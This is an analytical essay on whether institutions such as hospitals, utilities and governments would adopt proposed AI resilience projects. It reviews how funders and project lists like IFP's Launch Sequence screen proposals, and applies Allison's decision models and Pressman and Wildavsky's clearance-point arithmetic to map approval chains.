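# Testing whether institutions would adopt proposed AI resilience projects

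## What AI resilience projects are and who has to adopt them

AI resilience is the ability of society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A resilience project is a tool, organisation, standard, dataset or policy proposed to raise that ability. Researchers, think tanks and charitable funders have proposed many of them, from air cleaning in public buildings to outside inspection of AI companies. Few of these projects work by themselves. A hospital has to install the software, a ministry has to buy the equipment, or a standards body has to write a rule that somebody else enforces. A project's adopter is the organisation that must use, buy, enforce or maintain it for it to have any effect. A good project can still find no adopter, and funders can check for this, at least roughly, before they spend the money.

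### Where the idea comes from

The definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The review sorts resilience measures by function. Resistance measures are in place before a shock and make it less likely or less severe. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps prevent break-ins. Absorption measures keep vital functions going during the shock, such as splitting a network into segments so that one infected part does not bring down the rest. Recovery measures restore normal service, for example from offline backups that let the victim avoid paying a ransom. Adaptation measures, such as new liability laws, leave society less exposed to the next shock. One measure can serve several functions.

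The approach goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider impact. Most safety work on advanced AI acts on development and diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues expected that work to become less feasible as training costs fall and developers multiply. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore urged more work on the later steps and proposed measures to avoid dangerous uses, defend against the initial harm or remedy its effects.

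Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training employees to spot such messages and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot tell which files are real. The company has to take these measures itself, and so does every other company with secrets worth stealing. A safeguard inside an AI model needs only its developer's consent, while measures outside the model may need thousands of organisations to agree, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

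Researchers and funders use "resilience" differently. Bernardi and colleagues call the measures "adaptation" and reserve "resilience" for society's capacity to carry them out. The charitable funder Founders Pledge, in *Building global resilience to AI risks*, uses the word more narrowly, for a third layer of defence, after prevention and response, that keeps a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit arm of the company behind ChatGPT, uses it more broadly and includes research on making AI models themselves safe, much of which Bernardi and colleagues would class as changing the technology. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that the word could become an empty buzzword. They also report the objection that talk of resilience shifts responsibility to people downstream, who must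 then adjust to risks they did not create. This objection has some force for anyone seeking adopters.

Under any of these definitions, there is little evidence that the measures work. Bengio and colleagues judged current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI risks in particular. Bengio and colleagues' examples draw on precedents from harms that did not involve AI.

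*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability (the background conditions that expose it to harm), coping capacity (the means to respond right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that reduce risk). A trial on Australia found gaps in medical stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity practice. It produced no overall score, and without an agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries, the researchers found it hard to judge whether Australia's performance was adequate. Some of the indicators, such as how quickly organisations install security patches, measure adoption, but only across a whole country and after the fact. They are little help to a funder who wants to know whether a particular hospital group would adopt a particular tool.

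### Four projects and their adopters

Bengio and colleagues list their example measures in a table by type of risk and by function, but the table doesn't show who must carry out each one. Adding a column for this gives a very mixed list of adopters. Stockpiles of medicines need a health ministry with a budget, screening of DNA orders needs the companies that make DNA, and labels on synthetic video need the platforms that show it. Liability rules need a legislature, insurance needs insurers willing to write the policies, and media literacy needs schools with time to teach it.

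Biosecurity projects differ in who has to adopt them. *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba's essay setting out the OpenAI Foundation's programme, lists indoor air cleaning among the technologies that would help against engineered pandemics. Whoever runs the building has to adopt it, such as a school district, a hospital or an office landlord. In rented premises, the landlord owns the ducts and makes the decision, but the tenants benefit from the cleaner air. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers a biology model to vetted developers and to US government partners. For the government partners, an agency has to decide to build the model into its work.

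In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidised AI security tools, training and technical support to protecting essential services. Operators in the United States come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The adopter is the operator, for instance a water utility, which has to give a new tool access to its systems and find someone to act on the results. Zaremba expects less well-resourced organisations, which the programme is meant to help, to have a much harder time deploying such defences.

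AI developers have to adopt model safety projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The assessors need a secure place to work on site, access to staff, and rules on what they may publish and when. The company being inspected has to grant all of this, so its motive for continuing deserves more scrutiny than its ability to pay.

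To protect young people, Zaremba wants independent research on how AI affects learning and development, leading to safety standards for products and guidance on how schools deploy them. The final adopter is a school district choosing which AI products to allow in class. Funding the research covers only the first step, because someone must then turn it into a standard and AI companies must build products that meet it before the district's decision matters.

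The organisation that receives a grant is often not the one that would have to adopt the results. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and contain dangerous AI and to write recommendations for policymakers. Even if the think tank does everything it promised, the government may not act on the recommendations. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation took a different approach in October 2026 with a $50 million programme on AI in public services, which invites proposals from city partners. When a city applies for itself, the funder at least knows that someone in the institution that would adopt the project wants it.

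### Four questions about feasibility

People who call a project "feasible" may mean any of four things:

1. Can anyone build it?
2. Would it work against the harm in question?
3. Would a named adopter take it up?
4. Would the adopter keep it?

A project is technically feasible if someone can build it and it would work as described. It is institutionally feasible if a named adopter has the authority, money, staff and motive to take it up. Adoption here means that the adopter keeps using the project after the proposer's trial or funding ends. This is stricter than the definition in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, under which adoption happens when people or organisations start using a technology. The stricter definition suits resilience better because a shock may come years after launch, and an air cleaner, for example, protects people only if it is still running then.

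A project can work well and still not be adopted. In a hypothetical case, a non-profit builds an air cleaner for classrooms, and a careful trial shows that it removes most airborne virus. Running it costs a school district $400 per room per year in filters, electricity and staff time. The district gets $150 of that back, because fewer teachers fall ill and it hires fewer substitutes. Parents, neighbours and people in other towns gain benefits worth $1,000 from the outbreaks it prevents. Counting everyone, the device returns $1,150 on $400. But the district loses $250 per room, or $500,000 a year across 2,000 classrooms, from a budget that the school board has already allocated. The district therefore declines, and a better trial of the device would not have changed its decision.

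A grant of $300 per room would change the district's calculation, but only while the grant lasts. When the money stops, the district will stop using the machines unless something else has changed, such as a building code that now requires clean air or a drop in the price of filters. The project would then fail on the fourth question, though a funder who stopped tracking it at installation would have recorded a success. Subsidised security tools for utilities run the same risk.

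Bengio and colleagues explain that individual organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are diffuse, and that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. The remedies they list include advance commitments to buy a product, tax credits, public procurement, liability and insurance. These all change the adopter's incentives without changing the product itself.

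Even with enough money, the district may lack the authority to alter a building it rents or the staff to change 2,000 filters. Simons and colleagues cite three 2026 reports in which consulting firms attribute companies' struggles to expand their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) more to governance and organisational constraints than to technical limits. Consulting firms sell help with organisational problems, which gives them a reason to overstate those problems. Still, the companies struggled even though they expected to profit from the technology, and a resilience measure usually offers its adopter less.

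Founders Pledge argues that resilience is likely to be more tractable than prevention because it can build on existing practice in crisis management. That may well be right for the technical questions, but it leaves open whether institutions would adopt the projects. Spreading the work over many more organisations could make adoption harder.

### Why the matter is pressing

Until recently, grants for AI resilience were small, so a project that no institution adopted wasted little money. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in all, for projects that safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation now plans to put a combined $25 billion into AI resilience and life sciences. OpenAI said at least $1 billion would be spent over the coming year on those two fields and on programmes for jobs and communities, including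 early investments toward the $25 billion. In mid-2026, a few months after starting its resilience programme, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, over twenty times the British seed fund.

Zaremba wrote that the foundation would name the recipients soon. In October the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his essay as the latest on resilience, and none of the ten headlines on its news page in early November announced resilience grantees. The foundation did announce other grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) presented more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, part of the life-sciences side of the plan, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 non-profits that share $50 million. Until the foundation publishes a similar list for resilience, outsiders cannot tell which adopters the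 $130 million depends on, or whether anyone has asked them.

A further $40 billion a year in philanthropic funding may follow, depending on two stock-market listings, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Much of what companies pledge is in kind rather than cash. When the UK government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and access to their models (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Unused credits cost the giver almost nothing and protect no one, so the real size of such a pledge depends on take-up.

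Zaremba observes that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, and he expects them to have only years for AI. Cities, builders and inspectors had much longer to adopt building codes and electrical standards, two of his examples of success.

### The parts of a screen

A screen is any procedure that sorts proposals into those to pursue, change or drop. The funder first selects proposals from applications or from published project lists such as The Launch Sequence. The next step is to analyze how the adopter decides and look for every clearance point, meaning a step at which some person or body can approve, delay or stop the proposal. The base rate, the share of comparable proposals that institutions adopted in the past, provides a starting estimate and a check on experts' predictions. Surveys and interviews then gather views on the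 proposal from specialists and from the people who would have to use it. In a tabletop exercise, officials or managers talk through how they would use the project in an imagined crisis, and in a pilot, a working institution uses it for a limited time. Last, the funder can ask for a conditional commitment, the adopter's promise to buy, use or enforce the project if it meets stated conditions. A mistake at any of these steps can also eliminate a project that an institution would have adopted, which counts against the screen.

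## How funders and project lists choose proposals

Think tanks and funders often screen a proposal long before any hospital or ministry hears of it. One of the best documented screens is run by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In 2025 it invited researchers and engineers to write 16 plans for AI projects in science and security, and published them as *The Launch Sequence*. In January 2026 it turned the collection into a standing call for proposals, open to anyone. The OpenAI Foundation had by then committed $25 billion, and IFP wrote that philanthropies and officials were asking it for more ideas on where such money should go.

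### A proposal's path through The Launch Sequence

A proposal starts as a pitch of 200 to 400 words. IFP asks the author to explain why the problem matters, for instance in lives or dollars, why market forces won't solve it fast enough, and how to build or implement a specific solution. IFP considers only projects that address a gap in policy or a market failure, where companies lack the incentive to supply something useful. It aims to reply within a few weeks, which gives it time to research the area and consult its advisers and other specialists.

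An author whose pitch succeeds writes a more detailed outline. If the outline is promising, IFP's staff help turn it into a plan of under 2,000 words, with comments from outside experts. An accepted pitch takes 8 to 14 weeks to become a published plan. IFP then introduces the author to funders, policymakers and possible co-founders. Authors don't have to carry out their own plans, so IFP also helps find someone to lead the project. IFP pays $10,000 for a published plan and $1,000 to someone who supplies only the idea.

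IFP does not consult the intended adopter at any step, though an outside expert may happen to work for one. Some of the advisers have worked in government. Tom Kalil was a deputy director at the White House science office, and Kathleen Fisher ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But they mostly have experience starting and funding research, and a water utility or a school district has different needs. IFP promises introductions to policymakers only after publication, when the plan is finished.

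One idea on IFP's list is a non-profit that would collect faint signs of bioterrorism from DNA makers, equipment vendors and AI companies, and pass the serious ones to the authorities. A pitch for it could easily meet the criteria, because the solution is concrete and no single company has much reason to build it. But the non-profit would be useless unless those companies agreed to report on their customers and a law enforcement agency agreed to act on the reports. Spending an afternoon calling a few DNA makers' lawyers would probably reveal more about its prospects than another round of expert comments.

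The market-failure test makes the omission more serious. Projects pass it because nobody profits enough to build them unprompted, and often the adopter wouldn't profit either. The hypothetical classroom air cleaner, which costs a school district more than it saves, would pass. Adoption is less of a problem where a funder can pay once and users then get the result for free. For example, one of the 2025 plans is for a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to help find new antibiotics, and researchers need little persuading to download data.

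In the foreword to the 2025 collection, IFP predicted that government procurement would delay AI-rewritten software for critical infrastructure, and argued that this problem could be tackled now. But IFP has not made slow adoption something it asks every applicant about.

### What became of the 2025 plans

When IFP opened the new call, it reported that many of the plans had gained "real-world traction". Its account covers nine of the 16 plans. Most of the plans were only five months old at the time, so the short list of results doesn't reflect badly on them. However, IFP was assessing its own work, and the results it lists vary widely in how close they come to actual use.

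X-Labs has advanced furthest of these proposals. Caleb Watney proposed that the government fund independent research institutions instead of small university projects. IFP wrote that his plan had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. In December 2025, the NSF asked for public comments on the programme, which it then called Tech Labs. In May 2026, *NSF Announces $1.5 Billion X-Labs Initiative to Pursue Generational Breakthrough Science Efforts* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported the launch under the name X-Labs, with a budget of up to $1.5 billion over ten years. On 7 December 2026, the NSF announced that it intended to make its first awards to seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. Four more topics are to follow.

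It is harder to say how much of this Watney's plan caused. The NSF thanked think tanks, study commissions and the scientific community in general terms, without naming IFP. Correa (2026), who heads the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces X-Labs to independent laboratories that philanthropists had already supported. Watney had also argued for X-Labs in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* before The Launch Sequence existed, so IFP did not discover the idea through its selection. He asked for 20 labs at $10 million to $50 million a year each, or at least $200 million a year in total, whereas the NSF's programme averages $150 million.

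The NSF eventually used Watney's name for the programme, X-Labs, which suggests that someone there had read his proposal. IFP's page for the collection includes praise from Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF's assistant director for technology, innovation and partnerships, whose directorate gathered the public comments on the programme. So the plan that went furthest had a sympathetic reader inside the agency that had to adopt it. The plan was also fairly close to the agency's ordinary work, since the NSF already funds research and only had to give out some of the money differently. A hospital would find it much harder to install and maintain an unfamiliar security tool, so X-Labs is weak evidence about whether institutions would adopt most resilience projects.

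Two of the plans lead to bills. The *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act* concerns a different agency, the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. It would give some research organisations $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to Rep. Josh Harder's *Harder Unveils Landmark Legislation to Supercharge Medical Breakthroughs at Top Science Agency* (2026). The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. In June 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act of 2025* (2025), still listed only one action, the bill's introduction on 10 December 2025. The other bill would draw on The Replication Engine, a plan to automatically check published scientific results. In January 2026 that bill was still being drafted, and IFP named neither a sponsor nor a date.

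Two more plans have attracted funding. IFP's *Biotech's Lost Archive* argues for opening up the records that drug companies file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so that AI tools can learn how to get a drug approved. In January 2026 a philanthropic fund set out to buy such records from the companies. This doesn't require the FDA to change its rules, but companies must be willing to sell, and no purchase seems to have been publicly reported since. *The Great Refactor* proposes a way to make open-source code safer, and its author won grants from IFP and others to explore founding a non-profit.

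For the remaining five plans, IFP reported that the authors were "continuing to build their solutions" at places such as DARPA and the research institute RAND. Some of that work presumably began before the plans did. The work shows that IFP picked authors who were serious about their subjects, but the screen didn't cause it.

In January, IFP did not report that any adopter was using any of the 16 proposals. Eleven months later, the NSF programme comes closest to adoption, because the agency is committing its own money. It will count as adoption only if the NSF keeps funding X-Labs after the first awards.

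### Other ways of choosing

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, screened many more ideas and spent much less time on each. In 2023 it wanted to find projects it might help start to reduce existential risk, mostly from AI. It collected about 300 ideas, roughly four-fifths of them from outside. Three researchers scored them on a weighted list of factors, at about two minutes per idea. One or two trusted specialists then commented on the top ideas, and a researcher spent about half an hour on each of the best 30 while a colleague checked the reasoning. The team published 20. The process took about 100 hours, or 20 minutes per idea on average.

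The researchers acknowledged that their first screen was rough. They estimated a 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, close to the rate in their previous round. For 20 ideas, this second look would have taken 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as the entire first screen, and eliminated about eight. A reader asked whether they knew why each project hadn't happened already. They replied that they had not considered this explicitly, though they had a rough idea in each case. The question is useful because sometimes the organisation that would have to act doesn't want to.

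One of their five favourite ideas was to help AI companies coordinate on safety standards. They had recognised that the companies' agreement was probably what was missing. A reader then pointed out that the companies' own governance teams were much better placed to win that agreement, and that a new industry forum seemed to have exactly this aim. A member of the team largely agreed, and after this one comment about the adopters thought the project less promising than when they had listed it.

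Public research funders use far more reviewers. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, the UK AI Security Institute reported receiving over 300 applications for its seed grants. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel judged those on merit and potential impact, and the institute chose 20. The institute does not mention testing whether anyone would use the results. Some of the winners, however, are close to being users themselves. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is a partner in a project on AI in high-hazard industries, and a regulator has less reason to ignore findings that its own staff produced.

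OpenAI was more selective still when it funded outside work on economic opportunity and resilience in August 2026. More than 400 people and organisations responded, and it chose 14 projects, five of them on resilience (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). They share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, and will report in 2027 after six months of work. OpenAI wanted projects that could contribute to public understanding and policy development, but published no scoring criteria with the awards. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, noted that the US recipients come from across the political spectrum. That could help their ideas get considered whichever party is in power.

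A few of the projects will study whether institutions could adopt their proposals as part of the funded work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, will first test whether countries can legally share information about biological risks from AI, then design a system for sharing it. A public teaching hospital in São Paulo will evaluate a prototype for organising patients' records, and would be an obvious first user if the prototype works. These projects address questions about adopters after the grant is made, which is reasonable when the grant is small and meant to answer them.

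The *AI Resilience Project Database* merges the existing project lists that its compilers could easily find, without selecting among the proposals. The compilers state that they don't endorse every idea. Each entry has a category, a stage, a summary and its sources. A funder can use these to spot duplicates and gaps, but the database has no column for the institution that would adopt the project. An idea may appear on several lists only because it is popular with the people who write them.

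| Procedure | Importance | Technical feasibility | Team | Adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Launch Sequence | Size of the problem; why the market won't solve it | Concrete solution and how to build it; expert comments | Optional; IFP helps find a lead | No question |
| Rethink Priorities | Guess at impact if execution is excellent | Considered indirectly; specialists' comments | Judged ideas without a team | No explicit question |
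| UK AI Security Institute | Potential impact | Presumably part of "merit" | Presumably part of "merit" | No published criterion |
| OpenAI's policy grants | Value for public understanding and policy | No published criterion | Independent organisations | No published criterion |
| AI Resilience Project Database | Describes the problem, without a rating | Describes what to do, without a rating | No column | No column |

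The gap in the last column is consistent, though reviewers may of course have raised the matter in private.

### The case for light screening

The most obvious reason funders ask for so little is speed. IFP complains that American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant and that lead scientists spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. In AI, a plan may no longer fit the problem after 20 months. Newer funders promise to be much faster. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, offered around $10 million. The first application should take under an hour, and the foundation expected to decide within eight weeks. Light screening also suits small grants. OpenAI's 14 grants average about $71,000 in cash, and a long enquiry into each could cost a good part of that.

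Light screening also leaves room for ideas that are unusual or half-formed. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) scheme pays people a salary for a year, with $150,000 in seed funding, while they work out what organisation or project to start in AI governance and safety. Until they choose one, they may have no adopter to ask. Rethink Priorities scored its ideas by the impact they would have if execution went very well, at about the 90th percentile, because it expected most of the benefit to come from a few outstanding successes. On that view, a funder should accept many failures, and a screen that rejects one of the rare successes can do more harm than good.

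This argument is weaker for resilience projects than for ordinary start-ups, because founders who execute very well improve the product and the sales pitch but do not increase a school district's budget.

Asking an adopter does not have to take long, either. In a forerunner of The Launch Sequence, IFP worked with the Day One Project, a science-policy programme, to help 18 contributors write policy memos. FAS (2022) recorded that the contributors sought feedback from veteran policymakers and published, all within seven weeks, which is less than the minimum for a Launch Sequence plan today. Veteran policymakers are much closer to the role of the official who would have to sign than another technical expert is, though they are not that official. IFP could ask at the outline stage who would have to use the project and whether the author has spoken to them. If not, IFP could contact them itself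 during the weeks it already spends on expert comments, and keep the idea under consideration in the meantime.

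## How organisations decide, and what expert proposals leave out

A proposal can meet all of the Institute for Progress's criteria and still end with a recommendation like "the government should require audits" or "hospitals should adopt the tool". Such recommendations assume that an organisation decides as one person would, by comparing the options and choosing the one the evidence favours. That is roughly true of a small firm whose owner signs every cheque, but not of a ministry. A funder who forgets this will overrate proposals that are good for the public but a nuisance for the officials who have to process them.

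### Three models of one decision

The best-known criticism of this shorthand comes from the study of foreign policy. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) pointed out that analysts usually explain a country's action by finding a goal that would make it a sensible choice. For example, they ask why the Soviet Union decided to put missiles in Cuba, then look for the objective that best fits the details. Allison argued that policy actually comes from "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He kept the rational actor as one model and added two others.

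He explained the difference with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is making them according to a plan. After several games, the watcher may suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or several players may share control of the pieces and bargain over every move. Black can then lose a knight for no comparable gain because the exchange leaves the black rook guarding the palace on that side of the board, which benefits the player who represents the rook.

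In the routine model, large organisations produce what looks like a choice by following standard procedures. When an organisation produces something, the analyst infers that it already had procedures for producing that kind of thing. The same reasoning gives a rough forecast that an adopter with no procedure for anything like the project probably won't be running it soon. This tendency to continue existing routines is called organisational inertia, and it helps explain why the National Science Foundation could take up X-Labs fairly easily. In the bargaining model, the outcome depends on which officials take part, what each of them wants and how much power each has, so it may not match anyone's plan.

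A proposal by Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, is specific enough to try all three models on. The Kurdistan Regional Government in Iraq runs a digital payroll programme, MyAccount, for more than 800,000 civil servants, pensioners and other beneficiaries. Aqrawi-Whitcomb imagines the government buying AI for it in the near future. Such a system might flag a salary and delay it. The region suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026, so officials may have to run the payroll with no connection and incomplete records. She wants the purchase contract to require four safeguards:

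- a data sheet on the system's sources and known limits
- a log of its decisions
- a protocol naming who can pause or reverse them
- a protocol for working when data, connectivity or staff run short

If the government is a rational actor, it will probably agree to the safeguards. They should cost little compared with a failure that leaves several hundred thousand people unpaid, and the buyer has the most leverage over the vendor before signing. Aqrawi-Whitcomb makes nearly the same argument, and it is a good one. A funder persuaded by it would pay for better evidence of the risk and send that evidence to the government.

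An analyst using the routine model would look at the office that drafts the contract and the template it uses. If the template has no clause on decision logs, the drafter will most likely copy the last software contract. Later, somebody in the payroll office has to read the log and rehearse paying salaries with the system down. An office that already has a manual procedure for power cuts can extend it, but one without may file the new protocol and forget it. Aqrawi-Whitcomb anticipates part of this problem. She notes that institutions under stress lack the lawyers and full-time auditors that wealthy governments take for granted, so she asks only for a minimum set of safeguards. Under the routine model, the best use of a grant might be to write model contract clauses and train the procurement staff.

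Applying the bargaining model requires knowing what each person involved wants. Suppose that a finance minister wants the system running before the next budget. The head of payroll dislikes a log that would show who delayed which payments, and the vendor warns that a rollback function will take another six months. The auditors want all four safeguards but don't sign the contract. The likely result is a contract that includes the data sheet, which burdens no official, but omits the protocol that names a responsible person. In a real case, a funder could learn these positions in a few conversations. More evidence about the risk would not change them much, but offering to pay for the vendor's extra months might.

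The models have serious weaknesses as theory. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) found it hard to tell what each model assumes, and concluded that several key claims in the routine model are logically wrong. When they classified the models by their assumptions, the routine and bargaining models could both fit the same category, in which many imperfectly rational people want different things. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that the revised edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved. Allison also confined his argument to foreign affairs, so a funder can't use the models to estimate how likely a payroll office is to accept a safeguard. But each model prompts different questions about a proposal, and a proposal that holds up only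 under the rational model's questions needs more work.

Bendor and Hammond point out that people with the same goal can still fail to act together, because each sees a different part of the situation and someone has to decide who tells what to whom. For example, a hospital's security team and its purchasing office may both want a new tool, yet each may spend months waiting for the other to write the specification. This kind of problem is easy to miss when looking for opponents.

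### Seventy approvals

A project in Oakland, California, made this problem famous. The Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, funded a hangar and terminal there, which a private company would lease and staff partly with minority workers. As O'Toole (2011) retells it in *The EDA in Oakland*, the project had its money, local leaders seemed favourable and there was little conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky blamed "prosaic and everyday" causes: various participants had to give numerous approvals and then keep to what they had agreed.

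Pressman and Wildavsky put the difficulty into a formula. Suppose that a programme has n clearance points, that each agrees with probability p, and that no decision affects any other. The chance that all of them agree is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. With two points at 0.90 it is 0.81. Pressman and Wildavsky worked with 70 agreements, and drew up a table much like this one:

| Chance of agreement at each point | Chance that all 70 agree | Agreements that bring the chance below one half |
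|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |

Even if each official is 95% likely to agree, the programme has only about a 3% chance of getting all 70 approvals. The right-hand column is more useful for resilience projects, since few of them need 70 approvals but many need seven. A water utility that wants to install a security tool might need approval from its head of operations, security lead, lawyers, finance office and board, as well as a regulator and the vendor of its control system. If each is 90% likely to agree, the chance that all seven do is about 48%.

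The formula is also extremely sensitive to p. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 makes success 18 times as likely, and nobody can estimate the probability that an official will agree to within four percentage points. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the model and found no empirical basis for the range of probabilities that Pressman and Wildavsky used. He concluded that their proof depends on its assumptions and computations, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes proceed. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to the story afterwards. A single disappointing case can't show how often programmes fail. Records of what institutions went on to adopt are a much better guide to the odds.

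p^n holds only if every approval is necessary, each official decides independently, and the first refusal ends the matter. Some decisions come close to this. For example, a city applying for a grant with a fixed deadline may need five signatures by Friday, and one refusal ends the application. Most decisions give the proposer more flexibility.

Elinor Bowen objected in 1982 that approvals are neither independent nor final, since an official who refuses in March may agree in June. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.80, three attempts raise the chance of approval at each point to 0.992, because the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.008. Over 70 points, the chance of getting every approval rises from about one in six million to 0.57.

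The improvement depends on its assumptions as much as the original pessimistic estimate did. It assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Some refusals do have temporary causes, such as a bad mood, a full calendar or an unclear form. Others are permanent, for example because the law gives the official no power to agree. Suppose that a quarter of those who refuse at first can never agree. Three attempts then raise the probability for the whole chain to only about 0.02, and even unlimited attempts can't raise it above 0.03. The proposer should therefore find out the reason for a refusal before trying again, because it matters more than the number of refusals.

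Persistence also takes time. If each attempt takes two weeks and the proposer must approach the 70 points one after another, the chain takes two years and eight months even if everyone agrees on the first attempt. With up to three attempts at each point, it takes about three years and four months on average, assuming that nobody refuses for good. A school district could tolerate that delay for air cleaners, but a tool built around a particular AI model may be obsolete by then.

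Bowen also suggested packaging clearances, starting a bandwagon and reducing the policy. Packaging means obtaining several approvals together. If the proposer can settle the 70 approvals in ten meetings, and each meeting succeeds with probability 0.95, the chance of clearing them all is about 0.60. Reducing the policy means dropping the parts that need the most approvals. The security tool for the water utility might start on office computers but not the pumps, so the regulator and the control-system vendor would have nothing to approve.

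A bandwagon works because officials watch each other. If a programme needs agreement at 70 points, each with probability 0.99, the chance of agreement at all of them is 0.49 when the decisions are independent. It rises to 0.99 when everyone follows one leader, because only the leader's decision is uncertain. Dependence can also lower the chance, to 0.30 if satisfying one official always annoys another, so that refusals never coincide. A privacy office and a police force reviewing the same reporting system could easily be in that position, because every extra data field that pleases the police gives the privacy office a new reason to refuse. Alexander suggests that success may require organisations to depend on one another, which would make the independent case a poor description of programmes that work.

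These calculations can help a funder compare two versions of the same project, but none of them can give a believable probability for a real proposal. A version with six approvals, five of them repeatable, is almost certainly easier than one with 20 approvals and a fixed deadline, whatever the true value of p.

### Mapping the decision chain

A funder can turn all this into a short enquiry. The easiest way to do it is to start from the day when somebody would use the project in earnest and work backwards, asking at each step who had to agree or act just before. The result should fill in seven entries:

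1. The adopter, by name. "Hospitals" is a category, and no one can telephone it.
2. The official who decides, by job title at least. This is the person whose signature commits the adopter.
3. The legal authority. It may come from a statute, a regulation, a contract or the official's ordinary powers of management.
4. The budget line, for running the project as well as buying it.
5. The person who maintains the result after the grant ends.
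6. Everyone who can block it, including people outside the adopter.
7. Everyone who loses by it, in money, time, discretion or reputation.

Aqrawi-Whitcomb's payroll proposal answers more of these than most, and it is short enough for the gaps to be visible.

| Entry | In the proposal | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | Kurdistan Regional Government, for MyAccount | Which office would own the contract |
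| Deciding official | Not named | Who signs, and above what sum |
| Legal authority | Terms of the purchase contract | Whether procurement rules allow these terms |
| Budget line | Donors should count safeguards as part of the cost | Which donor or budget, and for how many years |
| Maintainer | A protocol would name who can pause or reverse decisions | Who reads the log and runs the rehearsals |
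| Who can block it | Not named | Whether the vendor or another ministry can refuse |
| Who loses | Local firms, if the requirements grow too heavy | Whether the log would expose officials |

If an entry is empty, it is worth telephoning to ask about it before rejecting the proposal, since authors often know more than they write down and early ideas may have several possible adopters. But if nobody can fill in the second entry after a few weeks of asking, the project probably interests people but has no organisation that would adopt it.

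Many people on the list of blockers only have a right to comment, and the proposer can go ahead over their objections, though it may be unwise. Others are what political scientists call veto players, people or bodies whose agreement is necessary for a change. One veto player may control several clearance points, and two who always want the same thing count in practice as one, so thirty signatures inside one finance department can be easier to obtain than three from a mayor, a trade union and a landlord. For each veto player, the funder should record whether a refusal would be final, what would change it, and whose opinion the veto player follows. These notes go out of date quickly, because an election or a crisis can suddenly remove an obstacle.

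Funders tend not to ask who would lose from a proposal, perhaps because the question feels rude. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, Zeckhauser (1981) assumes that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examined ten pieces of US environmental legislation for devices that spread the gains and losses, such as joining a measure to other legislation or phasing it in. He also built models that compare policies partly by their chance of adoption.

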